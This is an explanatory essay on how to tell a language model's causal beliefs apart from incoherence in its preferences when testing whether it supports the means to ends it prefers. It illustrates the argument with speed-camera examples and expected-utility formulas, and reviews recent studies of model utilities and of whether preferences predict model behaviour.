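# Separating causal beliefs from preference incoherence in means-ends tests of language models

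## What does a means-ends test ask of a language model?

A means-ends test checks whether a language model that prefers some outcome also supports the actions that would bring it about. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The experimenter finds an outcome the model prefers, the *end*, and then names an action or policy that might produce it, the *means*. The model supports the means if it chooses or endorses it over a stated alternative. A *means-ends gap* occurs when the model prefers the end but does not support a means that the experimenter believes would produce it. Such gaps bear on a wider dispute over whether models have values in any serious sense. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models have preferences orderly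 enough to count as a value system, one that may guide their decisions, and a means-ends gap looks like evidence against that claim.

Suppose an experimenter offers a model two futures, one in which a country's road deaths fall by a tenth and one in which they stay the same, and the model picks the first nearly every time. The experimenter then offers it two policies, more speed cameras or the present number, and the model picks the present number. The two choices may still be consistent. The model may expect cameras to save lives but reject them because it gives more weight to privacy, or to what fines do to poor drivers. Or it may doubt that cameras save lives, since drivers can brake at the camera and speed up again after it. That doubt is a *causal belief*, the model's own estimate of what an action would bring about, and a model that holds it can still strongly prefer fewer deaths. *Preference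 incoherence* is a pattern of support that the model's causal beliefs and its other preferences cannot jointly explain.

### Putting the question to a model

A *prompt* is the text that an experimenter gives a model. The model's *context* is everything available to it when it answers, including any earlier exchange. Models tend to answer an open question about speed cameras with several paragraphs of considerations, which are hard to score, so researchers often use a *forced choice* instead. Mazeika and colleagues show the model two descriptions labeled A and B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and tell it to reply with only the letter. Some of their 500 outcomes read like ends (global poverty falls by 10%) and some read like means (the United States introduces a national carbon tax). They also used this procedure on a separate set of 150 policy proposals. Questions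 about road deaths and speed cameras can take the same form.

A single reply is weak evidence because chance affects what a model writes. A model writes in small units of text called tokens. It computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, base their whole method on this step. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model prints the highest-scoring token every time; at very high values, the scores hardly matter. At ordinary settings, a model that usually chooses against cameras may still print the letter for cameras in, say, three of ten tries. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked most of their questions ten times each, at a temperature of 1.0, and worked with the proportions.

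The order of the options also matters. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. They conclude that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference when the format doesn't offer that option, and they average the results over both orders so that such cases count as fifty-fifty. In their data, this averaging also makes a model's choices easier to fit with a single set of utilities. Buchanan and Foster count sensitivity to position as a failure of rational choice, though they too find that it affects a model's actual choices only when the model is close to indifferent. An experimenter who always lists "more speed cameras" second could therefore mistake a tendency to answer "A" for opposition to cameras.

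A model's answer to one question can also affect its answer to the next. If it has just written that cameras would probably cut deaths, it may make its next answer consistent with that. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that studies of people have the same problem, because asking subjects for their beliefs can contaminate what they do afterwards. With a language model, a tester can avoid this by asking for the belief and the action in separate contexts, so that the model sees neither answer when it gives the other. Earlier text can have a large influence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case was due to which piece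 of reasoning the model had in its context.

### What "preference" and "belief" mean for a model

To prefer one thing to another is to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing, so preference is always comparative (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Philosophers mostly regard preference as a judgment that explains a person's choices, whereas a tradition in economics identifies it with the choices themselves. For language models, it is enough to treat a preference or a belief as a quantity that an observer infers from some of the model's answers and uses to predict others. Smolin and Wilder treat belief this way. They give a model 16 prompts about each case, infer a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the replies, and check whether that number predicts the rest. It does so well for capable models and much less well for weak ones. They grant that a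 sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the model believes anything. Yamin and colleagues likewise ask only whether a model acts *as if* it held coherent beliefs. None of this involves a claim about consciousness, and "the model doubts that cameras work" is shorthand for a pattern in the model's output.

### The belief inside the instrumental requirement

Philosophers have long studied the same kind of gap in people as a question of instrumental rationality. On the usual account, which Brunero (2005) sets out in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, a person is instrumentally irrational if they intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, but don't intend the means. In an example he borrows from John Broome, Chris intends to buy a boat and believes that he must borrow money to do so. If Chris does not intend to borrow, the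 fault lies in the combination of his attitudes, and he can remove it by changing any one of them. He can decide to take the loan, give up the boat, or stop believing that he needs a loan, perhaps because he finds he has savings.

The belief is therefore part of the instrumental requirement. If Chris thinks he can pay in cash, there is nothing wrong with his refusing a loan, however much he wants the boat. A test that records what a model prefers and what it supports, but not what it believes, tests something closer to whether the model shares the experimenter's opinion about causes, and does not test the instrumental requirement.

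The belief doesn't have to be true either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he intends to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, he is mistaken, but his attitudes are still coherent. Similarly, if the evidence shows that speed cameras save lives, a model that believes otherwise has made a *causal-belief error*, but its refusal to support cameras may follow sensibly from that belief. Correcting the belief would then be a better way to change the model's answer than trying to change its values.

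Not every stated doubt should settle the matter, though. Brunero discusses a person who does not intend to study and restores consistency by deciding that the exam is impossible to pass. He finds this inauthentic, because the person could just study. If a model's estimate of what cameras achieve drops only when the question of supporting them is already in its context, that would raise a similar suspicion, which is another reason to ask for the estimate separately.

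Taken strictly, the requirement fits the speed-camera case badly, and hardly any model would violate it. It covers only means that the agent believes to be necessary. According to the encyclopedia, someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get them there can refuse to fly without being incoherent if they plan to go by sea. Cameras may not be necessary either, since lower speed limits or safer junctions might also reduce deaths. The requirement also concerns what people intend. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, holds that nobody is under a genuine requirement to take the means to an end that they merely happen to desire. A forced choice reveals which of two described worlds a model prefers, and a model that prefers the one with fewer road deaths has not undertaken to bring it about.

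### Expected utility

Most means are neither necessary for an end nor certain to achieve it. They change the chance of the end, and they have drawbacks of their own. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, suits such cases better because it treats belief as a matter of degree. Whether an agent should support a means then depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to work and how much the agent cares about its other effects.

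Two numbers carry this. A *subjective probability* is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that something will happen. A *utility* represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome relative to others. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability if the agent does A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it as

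EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

and the rule is to choose the act for which this sum is highest. Decision theorists disagree about how to read P_A(o). For a policy question the causal reading is the natural one: how likely is the outcome if the government installs the cameras? A model might hold that roads with cameras have more crashes than other roads, because authorities put cameras where crashes happen, and also hold that the cameras prevent some of them. Only the latter belief bears on whether to install more.

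Utilities have to reflect the strength of preferences as well as their order. The same encyclopedia entry imagines a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, and gives two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes identically (dry with free hands, then dry with an umbrella, then wet). With the first set, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. With the second, leaving it at home does, 4.4 to 4. So knowing that a model prefers fewer road deaths, but not how strongly, is not enough to say what it should think of cameras.

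One way of measuring strength uses gambles. If someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up their scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Mazeika and colleagues use the proportions from repeated forced choices instead. They treat the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and fit the curves so that

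P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If the square root equals 1, an outcome that wins 95% of its comparisons with a rival lies 1.64 units above it, and one that wins 60% lies only 0.25 above.

With invented numbers, the speed-camera case comes out as follows. The model's utilities are:

| | Road deaths fall | Road deaths do not fall |
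|---|---|---|
| No new cameras | 10 | 0 |
| New cameras | 8 | −2 |

The model clearly prefers fewer deaths and mildly dislikes cameras, which lower its utility by 2 units whether or not deaths fall. Say the model gives deaths a 0.2 chance of falling without new cameras and a 0.6 chance with them. The expected utility of doing nothing is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. The expected utility of adding cameras is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4, so the model should support them. The negative number has no special meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

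Suppose instead that the model puts the chance of fewer road deaths with cameras at only 0.3, and its utilities stay the same. The expected utility of the cameras falls to 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1, less than the 2 for doing nothing, so the model should reject them. Now suppose the chance is 0.6 again, but the model dislikes cameras more, so that they reduce utility by 5 units instead of 2. The bottom row of the table becomes 5 and −5, and the expected utility of the cameras is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1. The model should reject the cameras by the same margin in both cases, although the strength of its preference for fewer road deaths has not changed.

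## How can a causal belief create or hide an apparent inconsistency?

A model that wants fewer road deaths can reject speed cameras because it doubts that they work or because it dislikes them, and a single inequality covers both reasons. Let o be the end, a the action that might bring it about, and b the alternative that the experimenter offers in its place. The model should support a over b when

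[P(o | do a) − P(o | do b)] × [U(o) − U(not o)] + c > 0

P(o | do a) is the probability the model assigns to the end if somebody carries out a, and P(o | do b) is the probability it assigns to the end if they do b instead. The difference between them is the *believed effect* of a. U(o) − U(not o) is how much the model prefers getting the end to not getting it. The last term, c, covers everything else the model values or dislikes about a compared with b, such as the privacy drivers lose to a camera. The model should reject a if the total is negative, and can give either answer if it is zero.

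This is the expected-utility rule, rearranged. Suppose that a has some value of its own, k_a, which counts equally whether or not the end comes about. Then

EU(a) = U(not o) + P(o | do a) × [U(o) − U(not o)] + k_a

and the same holds for b with its own value k_b. Subtracting EU(b) from EU(a) cancels U(not o) and leaves the inequality, with c = k_a − k_b.

In the speed-camera example, the model values fewer deaths at 10 points and the cameras themselves at −2. It believes deaths have a 0.6 chance of falling with new cameras and a 0.2 chance without them, so the cameras' net value is (0.6 − 0.2) × 10 − 2 = 2, and the model should support them. With the same preferences, it should oppose them unless it believes they raise the chance of fewer deaths by more than 2/10, or 20 percentage points. It can therefore be fairly sure that cameras help a little and still have good reason to reject them.

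The believed effect also depends on the choice of b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a doctor who is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would neutralize the first, then combine with it into a third drug that also relieves the pain. Giving the second drug would help cause the relief, but the patient would get relief without it, so its believed effect is 1 − 1 = 0. Similarly, if the experimenter offers lower speed limits as the alternative to cameras, and a model expects both policies to work equally well, the believed effect of cameras is zero even though the model thinks cameras save lives.

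A model can also believe that a policy makes the outcome it wants less likely. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019) note in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* that some people have claimed that cameras increase collisions by making driving more erratic. If a model believes this and puts the chance of fewer deaths at 0.15 with cameras and 0.2 without, the total is −0.05 × 10 − 2 = −2.5. If it cares four times as much about deaths, the total falls to −4. The more this model wants fewer deaths, the more firmly it should reject cameras. This would look inconsistent to an experimenter who assumes that cameras work.

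The formula assumes that c stays the same whatever the model believes about the end. In practice it may not, since fines probably seem worse if they save nobody. Suppose c for cameras is 1 point if deaths fall and 3 points if they don't. The average c is then 1.8 points at a 0.6 chance of success and 2.4 at 0.3. Doubt therefore counts against cameras twice, by reducing the believed effect and by raising the average c.

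### Four combinations of belief and support

Take a model that wants the end and an action that the experimenter is sure will produce it. The model may believe that the action works or doubt it, and it may support the action or reject it. With c at zero, the combinations come out like this:

| | Supports the means | Rejects the means |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it works | Support fits belief; no gap recorded | Support conflicts with belief; gap recorded |
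| Doubts that it works | Support conflicts with belief; no gap recorded | Support fits belief; gap recorded |

An experimenter who assumes that every means works checks only whether the model supports it. If a model doubts that cameras reduce deaths and rejects them, its answers fit together, but the experimenter records them as inconsistent, which inflates the measured inconsistency. If the model supports cameras despite that doubt, the experimenter records its answers as consistent. This hides a conflict, because the model's preference for fewer deaths gives it no reason to support cameras. Both errors occur because the experimenter didn't measure whether the model believes cameras work, and they shift the measured inconsistency in opposite directions.

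Other preferences can explain the apparent conflicts. The encyclopedia gives an example of someone who believes a means would work but rejects it. Improving a college's policy requires unanimous approval, one old don resists every change, and the only way forward is to kill him. Nobody would call a reformer incoherent for refusing to kill him. In the formula, c is so negative that no believed effect could outweigh it. The amounts are smaller with cameras, but a dislike of 5 points still outweighs a believed effect worth 4.

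Support without belief can also be coherent. A model may think that cameras have no effect on road deaths but like them because they slow drivers down and make the street quieter. Its believed effect is zero and c is positive, so it should support them. Or the model may think that the means is unlikely to work but still has some chance. In a case that the encyclopedia takes from Jackson and Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate can review a book only if he accepts the commission, but even then he is very unlikely to write the review. Suppose that accepting raises the chance of a review from 0 to 0.05 and that the review is worth 10 points to him. Accepting then has an expected benefit of 0.5 points, which is enough to justify it if the drawbacks are smaller than that. "Doubts that it works" can therefore mean a small believed effect or none, and a small effect can justify an action with few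 drawbacks.

The same reasoning can make an apparently sensible combination of belief and support puzzling. If a model believes cameras work and supports them, but its other answers imply that it dislikes them by more than the 4 points they would add, its support needs explaining. If a model doubts that cameras work but likes them for their other effects, its rejection of them also needs explaining. A conflict between support and belief is therefore a reason to suspect preference incoherence, but the suspicion is justified only if c cannot explain the choice. Many reasons can contribute to c, and some may also affect the belief, since a model that likes an action may rate it as more effective.

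### Two models with the same gap

An invented example shows how badly the two mistakes can mislead. An experimenter tests two models on 100 means, each to an end that both models want, and assumes that every means works. Each model believes that 70 of the means work and doubts that the other 30 do. Nothing else about the means matters to either model, so c is zero.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
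| Believed effective and supported | 60 | 40 |
| Believed effective and rejected | 10 | 30 |
| Doubted and supported | 6 | 26 |
| Doubted and rejected | 24 | 4 |
| Naive gap (all rejections) | 34% | 34% |
| Support conflicts with belief | 16% | 56% |

Each model rejects 34 of the 100 means, so the experimenter reports the same means-ends gap for both. But model A doubts 24 of the means it rejects. Its choices conflict with its beliefs for only 16 of the 100 means, because it rejects 10 that it believes in and supports 6 that it doubts. Model B's choices conflict with its beliefs for 56 of the 100, because it rejects 30 that it believes in and supports 26 that it doubts. It supports 87% of the means it doubts and 57% of the means it believes in.

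False conflicts and missed conflicts partly cancel in the naive figure. For model A, the experimenter wrongly adds 24 cases and misses 6, which makes the gap 18 points too large. For model B, he wrongly adds 4 and misses 26, which makes the gap 22 points too small. To correct this, he has to know which means the model doubts, not just how many. With 34 rejections and 30 doubted means, the share of conflicts could be anywhere from 4%, if the model rejects every means it doubts, to 64%, if it supports all of them.

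If c is not zero, some of model B's 56 conflicts may disappear. For example, most of the 30 effective means it rejects may be cruel, and the 26 doubtful ones it supports may be pleasant in themselves. Model B's record would still deserve a closer look than model A's, and the naive gap does not show this.

### Cameras as a sign and cameras as a cause

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" in the formula to distinguish acting from observing. P(o | do a) is the probability of o if someone intervenes to bring a about, while P(o | a) is the probability of o given that a is observed. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on can't infer either from the fact that it is running. Mathematically,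 turning the sprinkler on deletes only the link from the season to the sprinkler.

Speed cameras are like the sprinkler, because authorities put them where crashes are common. Under the English guidelines that Graham and colleagues list, a site should have had at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometer over three years, and at least eight that injured someone. A road with cameras is therefore likely to be dangerous, whatever effect the cameras have.

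In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 stretches of road are dangerous and 900 are safe. Without cameras, 50% of the dangerous stretches and 5% of the safe ones have a fatal crash in a given period. Cameras cut both rates by a fifth, to 40% and 4%. The authorities have installed cameras on 80 dangerous stretches and 20 safe ones.

| Chance of a fatal crash on a stretch of road | Cameras | No cameras |
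|---|---|---|
| Among stretches that have or lack cameras now | 32.8% | 6.0% |
| If all 1,000 stretches had or lacked cameras | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The support formula should use only the bottom row, which compares P(deaths | do cameras) with P(deaths | do no cameras). In that comparison, cameras reduce deaths. They appear to increase deaths in the top row, which compares P(deaths | cameras) with P(deaths | no cameras).

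An experimenter can create an apparent inconsistency by wording the belief question badly. If the question asks how likely a fatal crash is on a road with cameras, a well-informed model should give a high number, because cameras tend to be installed on dangerous roads. If the experimenter then records that number as the model's causal belief, the model appears to think that cameras cause fatal crashes, and its support for cameras seems to conflict with that belief.

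Careless comparisons can also make cameras look more effective than they are. Authorities tend to choose a site after several years with many collisions, and some sites would have improved anyway because those years were unusually bad by chance. Graham and colleagues compared how collisions changed after installation at 771 English camera sites with changes at points elsewhere on the roads. The estimated reduction was about 34% when they ignored differences between the sites, but about 15% when they adjusted for collision history, traffic and type of road. A model that had learned from crude before-and-after comparisons could therefore overestimate the benefit of cameras, while one that had learned from maps of crashes and cameras could infer that they cause collisions.

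Some evidence suggests that models are less careful about the difference between correlation and causation when someone wants advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on short cases about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that did not establish a cause. The models avoided a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice on the same correlation. Adding a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored their caution in most cases. The study used only six scenarios and scored how the models expressed themselves without asking for probabilities, so it doesn't establish that their estimates changed. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a belief a model states in an analytical setting is also the one behind its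 recommendation.

Decision theorists disagree about whether rational choice should always use the "do" probabilities. *Causal decision theory* uses them, while *evidential decision theory* uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so it rates an act more highly when the act is evidence of a good outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls this a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness, and notes that the two often go together. They differ when an act is a sign of a good state that it does not cause. Choosing cameras for a particular road need not raise that problem. Someone who already knows the road's crash record learns little more about its dangers from a decision to install a camera there, so an evidential theorist can also discount the misleading correlation. Means-ends tests need not settle the wider dispute as long as they avoid cases in which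 the model's own choice is evidence about the outcome.

### Mistaken models and mistaken experimenters

Support for a means can be coherent with a false causal belief, as with the man who took petrol for gin, or incoherent with a true one.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a model's failure to act on its beliefs separately from the inaccuracy of those beliefs. They had OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text-based grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. These beliefs are about the present state of the grid, but because each move has a fixed result, they also determine what the model should expect a move to do. The *belief-action gap* is the value the model loses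 by not making the best move under its estimated belief. A separate quantity measures the value it would gain from knowing its true position.

When Okcu and colleagues let the model reason before moving, the average belief-action gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27. The value of knowing the true position rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but on positions held out from the decoder's training, the decoder's best guess was right only 13% of the time, down from 35%. So the moves fitted the estimated beliefs better while the beliefs seemed to get worse. These measurements are rough. The inferred values predicted only 45% of unseen moves after reasoning, and a position may be harder to decode even if the model still represents it accurately. The opposite failure also appeared in three examples, where the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but chose that direction anyway.

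A model may also fail to take an effective means because it has not found one. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models repair simulated systems, such as a failing greenhouse, with about 25 controls and 15 experiments in which to learn what the controls did. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, gave both a working repair and a mostly correct causal account in 43% of cases. Chen and colleagues traced every experiment and found that models that had tried a working repair almost always recommended it. Without those traces, the final recommendations would have made most of the models look poor at pursuing the end they had been given. Most of the openly available models tested a control that mattered on its own in fewer than half of the systems, while the strongest models tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. The study did not measure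 what the models preferred, but its traces suggest that the main problem was missing causal knowledge.

For real policies, the errors follow patterns. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, asked 19 models to predict the results of published economics and finance studies from a description of the setting. The best models were right about 84% of the time on the basic version of the task. Across all the tasks, the models were right in 78% of cases where the study had found a positive effect, but in only 19% where it had found no significant effect. They tended, in other words, to expect effects that the studies did not find. A model that supports an ineffective subsidy because it expects the subsidy to create jobs has made a causal-belief error, and its preferences may be in perfect order. (A study can also miss a real effect, so some of these "errors" may not be errors.)

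The mistakes can also lean politically. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of 20 models on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. Seventeen models were more accurate when the published result favored the interventionist side, and the average gap across all 20 was about 10 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way. Matching the questions for difficulty barely reduced the gap. A model with this lean could reject an effective market policy and support an equally effective government program because it expects more from the program. An experimenter who took the published results as the model's beliefs might conclude that it cares about jobs only when the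 government creates them. The questions cover only the direction of an effect, though, so they cannot supply the believed effect size that the formula needs.

The experimenter may also be wrong. In *EconCausal*, three economists answered ten questions from each task and scored below the average of the commercial models on the basic prediction task. The sample is tiny, and the models may have seen some of the studies in training, but the result is enough to make disagreement with an expert a poor definition of model error.

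Whether a model's belief about speed cameras conflicts with the evidence depends on the exact claim. In *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, a 2010 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses health evidence, all 28 studies that measured crashes found fewer of them after cameras were installed. The reductions near the cameras ranged from 8% to 49%, and the reviewers judged the studies too uneven for a single estimate. This evidence conflicts with a belief that cameras have no effect on crashes, but not with a belief that they reduce crashes by 10%, even if the experimenter expects 34%.

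The speed-camera example had a more ambitious end, which was to cut a country's road deaths by a tenth. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarizes 51 studies in *Speed cameras* and reports that cameras reduce severe or fatal collisions by 21% compared with sites without cameras. If deaths fall by the same proportion and the effect does not spread to other roads, the new cameras would have to cover roads with nearly half of all road deaths to reduce the national total by a tenth. A model could accept every study in the summary and still reasonably doubt that a modest number of new cameras would achieve that.

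## What do published tests assume about the model's beliefs?

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models value the means to outcomes they prefer, or act on their preferences. One study found that models value some things as means. The other two found that models often do not perform better to get outcomes they prefer. Unmeasured causal beliefs could account for part of each finding.

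### Twenty chains of means and ends

Mazeika and colleagues tested directly whether models value some states because of what those states lead to. They wrote 20 small *Markov processes*, systems that move from one state to another with fixed probabilities. Each process had two starting states and two final states. In one process, working hard affects the chance of a promotion. As an example, they give a 70% chance of reaching the good final state from one starting state and a 20% chance from the other.

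They took the model's utilities for all four states and looked for rewards, attached only to the two endings, that would reproduce those utilities as closely as possible. In the simplest version, the predicted value of a starting state s is

V(s) = P(good | s) × r_good + P(bad | s) × r_bad

where r_good and r_bad are the fitted rewards. The mismatch that remains is the *instrumentality loss*. If the fit is perfect, the utilities of the two starting states differ by (0.7 − 0.2) × [U(good) − U(bad)], which is the support formula with c set to zero. So a model gets a low loss only if it roughly shares the assumed probabilities and cares about the starting states mainly for where they lead.

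The loss fell substantially as models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models treat the starting states as means to an end. They do not state whether the model read the probabilities or only the analysts used them. The latter seems more likely, because the study's usual forced choice shows only the two descriptions. If so, the loss combines any incoherence in the model's preferences with any disagreement between the model and the researchers about how people get promoted.

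The loss could then fall with scale even if small and large models followed their own beliefs equally well. Mazeika and colleagues measure capability by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Models that do well on it probably also know more about what leads to a promotion, so their beliefs should be closer to the researchers' probabilities, which would lower the loss.

### What the unrealistic probabilities rule out

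As a check, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the analysis with unrealistic probabilities, under which, for example, working hard makes a promotion less likely. The loss was much higher, so the procedure does not fit all probabilities equally well. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they made a similar check on their preference data by fitting utilities to a program that answers at random. The utilities predicted 50.3% of that program's remaining choices, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o.

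The check also helps show whether the model read and accepted the unrealistic probabilities. If it had, its utilities should have changed to match, and the loss should have stayed low. The loss did not stay low, so the model either never read them or kept to what it already thought. Either way, the utilities seem to depend on something the model learned in training, but that need not be a belief about causes.

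Three invented models show why. All of them assign a utility of 2 to being promoted and 0 to being passed over. Model 1 puts the chance of promotion at 0.7 with hard work and 0.2 without it, which matches the researchers' belief. Model 2 gives hard work little effect, with chances of 0.5 and 0.4. Both value hard work only as a means to promotion. Model 3 gives hard work no effect, with a chance of 0.45 either way, but assigns a utility of 0.3 to hard work itself and −0.3 to coasting.

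| | Utility of working hard | Utility of coasting | Average error, realistic probabilities | Average error, reversed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The errors are the distances from the values predicted with rewards fixed at 2 and 0. Fitting the rewards by least squares would shrink the errors without changing their order within a column. All three models fit worse when the probabilities are reversed, including model 3, whose beliefs include no causal connection. Model 3 also fits the realistic probabilities better than model 2, so ranking the two by loss would wrongly put model 3 first, even though only model 2 values hard work as a means.

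Model 3 is plausible. People write approvingly of hard work, and a model trained on their writing could rate it highly without connecting it to any particular promotion. Many good means are also well regarded in themselves, so a test that reverses the probabilities can't easily separate the two sources of utility. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the check only that causal dependencies underpin the utilities "in some cases".

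Their question also introduces the two options as "observations about the state of the world", so the model may treat an option as a sign of something else, as cameras are a sign of dangerous roads. Hard work can be a sign of a coming promotion as well as a cause of it, because people who work hard are often also ambitious or talented. The utilities could therefore reflect the correlation between effort and promotion, regardless of what the model thinks would happen if a given person decided to work harder.

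### An election without stated odds

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value uncertain prospects at their expected utility. In some questions, the options stated the odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the model's utility for the gamble with the expected utility at those odds. They report that the discrepancy was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU scores. In these questions, the analysts used the same probabilities they gave the model, though the model may not have accepted them.

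They then used *implicit lotteries*, in which the model has to supply the odds. Their example is "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028". A model's utility for this should equal the average of its utilities for each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by how likely that candidate is to win if a Democrat does. The discrepancy again shrank with capability, but the correlation was weaker (−0.68).

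That average needs probabilities as weights, and the preprint does not state whose probabilities they are. The choice can decide the result. Say a model assigns a utility of 1.0 to one candidate's victory, 0.2 to another's, and 0.4 to a Democratic victory. If the analysts think the first candidate is the likely winner and use a weight of 0.75, they expect a utility of 0.8 for a Democratic victory and record an error of 0.4. But if the model gives that candidate a 0.25 chance, weighting by the model's probabilities gives an expected utility of exactly 0.4 and no error. If the analysts chose whichever weights fit best, any utility between 0.2 and 1.0 would pass.

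Because the weights come from outside the model, the trend could reflect larger models' better political knowledge. It would be good evidence that larger models combine their beliefs and preferences more coherently if the test used each model's own weights, elicited separately. The weaker correlation could come from models disagreeing with the analysts about the odds, or from noisier questions.

### Advice and quiz answers for a favored cause

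Researchers can also test whether a model's preferences affect what it does for a user. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They had five leading models, which they do not name, compare 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs and rank 36 of them directly. The two orderings agreed closely for every model, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 means identical orderings, 0 no relation).

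In separate queries, the models were asked which of two recipients a user should donate to. Their advice closely followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice when the pair included recipients they ranked low.

This result requires only the simple causal belief that the recommended recipient gets the money if the user follows the advice. A model that prefers one recipient therefore has an obvious reason to recommend it. The question is also very close to the original preference question. Slama and colleagues add that their prompt acknowledged the decision as subjective, which may have allowed the models to use their own preferences. Beliefs could even explain the preferences themselves. A model may rank a recipient highly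 because it predicts that recipient will do more good per dollar, in which case the recipient is already a means to something else.

For the task-performance test, Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the model that it was helping a user in a competition and that correct answers would let the user donate the prize money to a named recipient. If preferences drive effort, models should answer more accurately for recipients they like. Two of the five models did, two showed no relation, and one tended toward the opposite. The effects were tiny. In one of the two models that fit the prediction, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

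They also tried harder tasks, using 53 GAIA questions that require tools such as web search and 16 Cybench hacking challenges. They found no significant effect of preference in any model, but they compared only each model's five favorite and five least favorite recipients and caution that the test could have missed a small effect.

The means in these tasks is a more careful answer, and it can help the recipient only in two steps. If care affects the donation only by making the answer correct, the believed effect is

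[P(correct | more care) − P(correct | usual care)] × [P(donation | correct) − P(donation | wrong)]

If a model expects extra care to raise its accuracy by two percentage points, and each correct answer to raise the chance of a donation by 50 points, then it expects extra care to raise that chance by only one point (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). For advice that the user is likely to follow, the expected effect could be 80 or 90 points. Preferences may therefore predict advice better than they predict accuracy, because the model expects advice to do more for the preferred end. In a similarly direct test in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models gave the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The model only has to name the painting, so there is little room for doubt that its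 action would work.

If taking extra care has no downside for the model, even a one-point effect is reason enough to take it. This holds for the least preferred recipient as well as the favorite, as long as the model would rather that recipient get the money than have no donation made. A ranking doesn't show whether the model has that preference, because it could rank a charity last out of 72 and still want it to receive a donation. A coherent model that cares about the donations and can try harder without any downside might therefore do its best for all 72, and its accuracy would then be unrelated to the ranking.

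The user's interests could have the same effect. The user wants a correct answer regardless of who gets the prize, and developers train models heavily to be helpful. Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may overwhelm the preferences. In the support formula, the wish to help is part of c and favors care in every condition.

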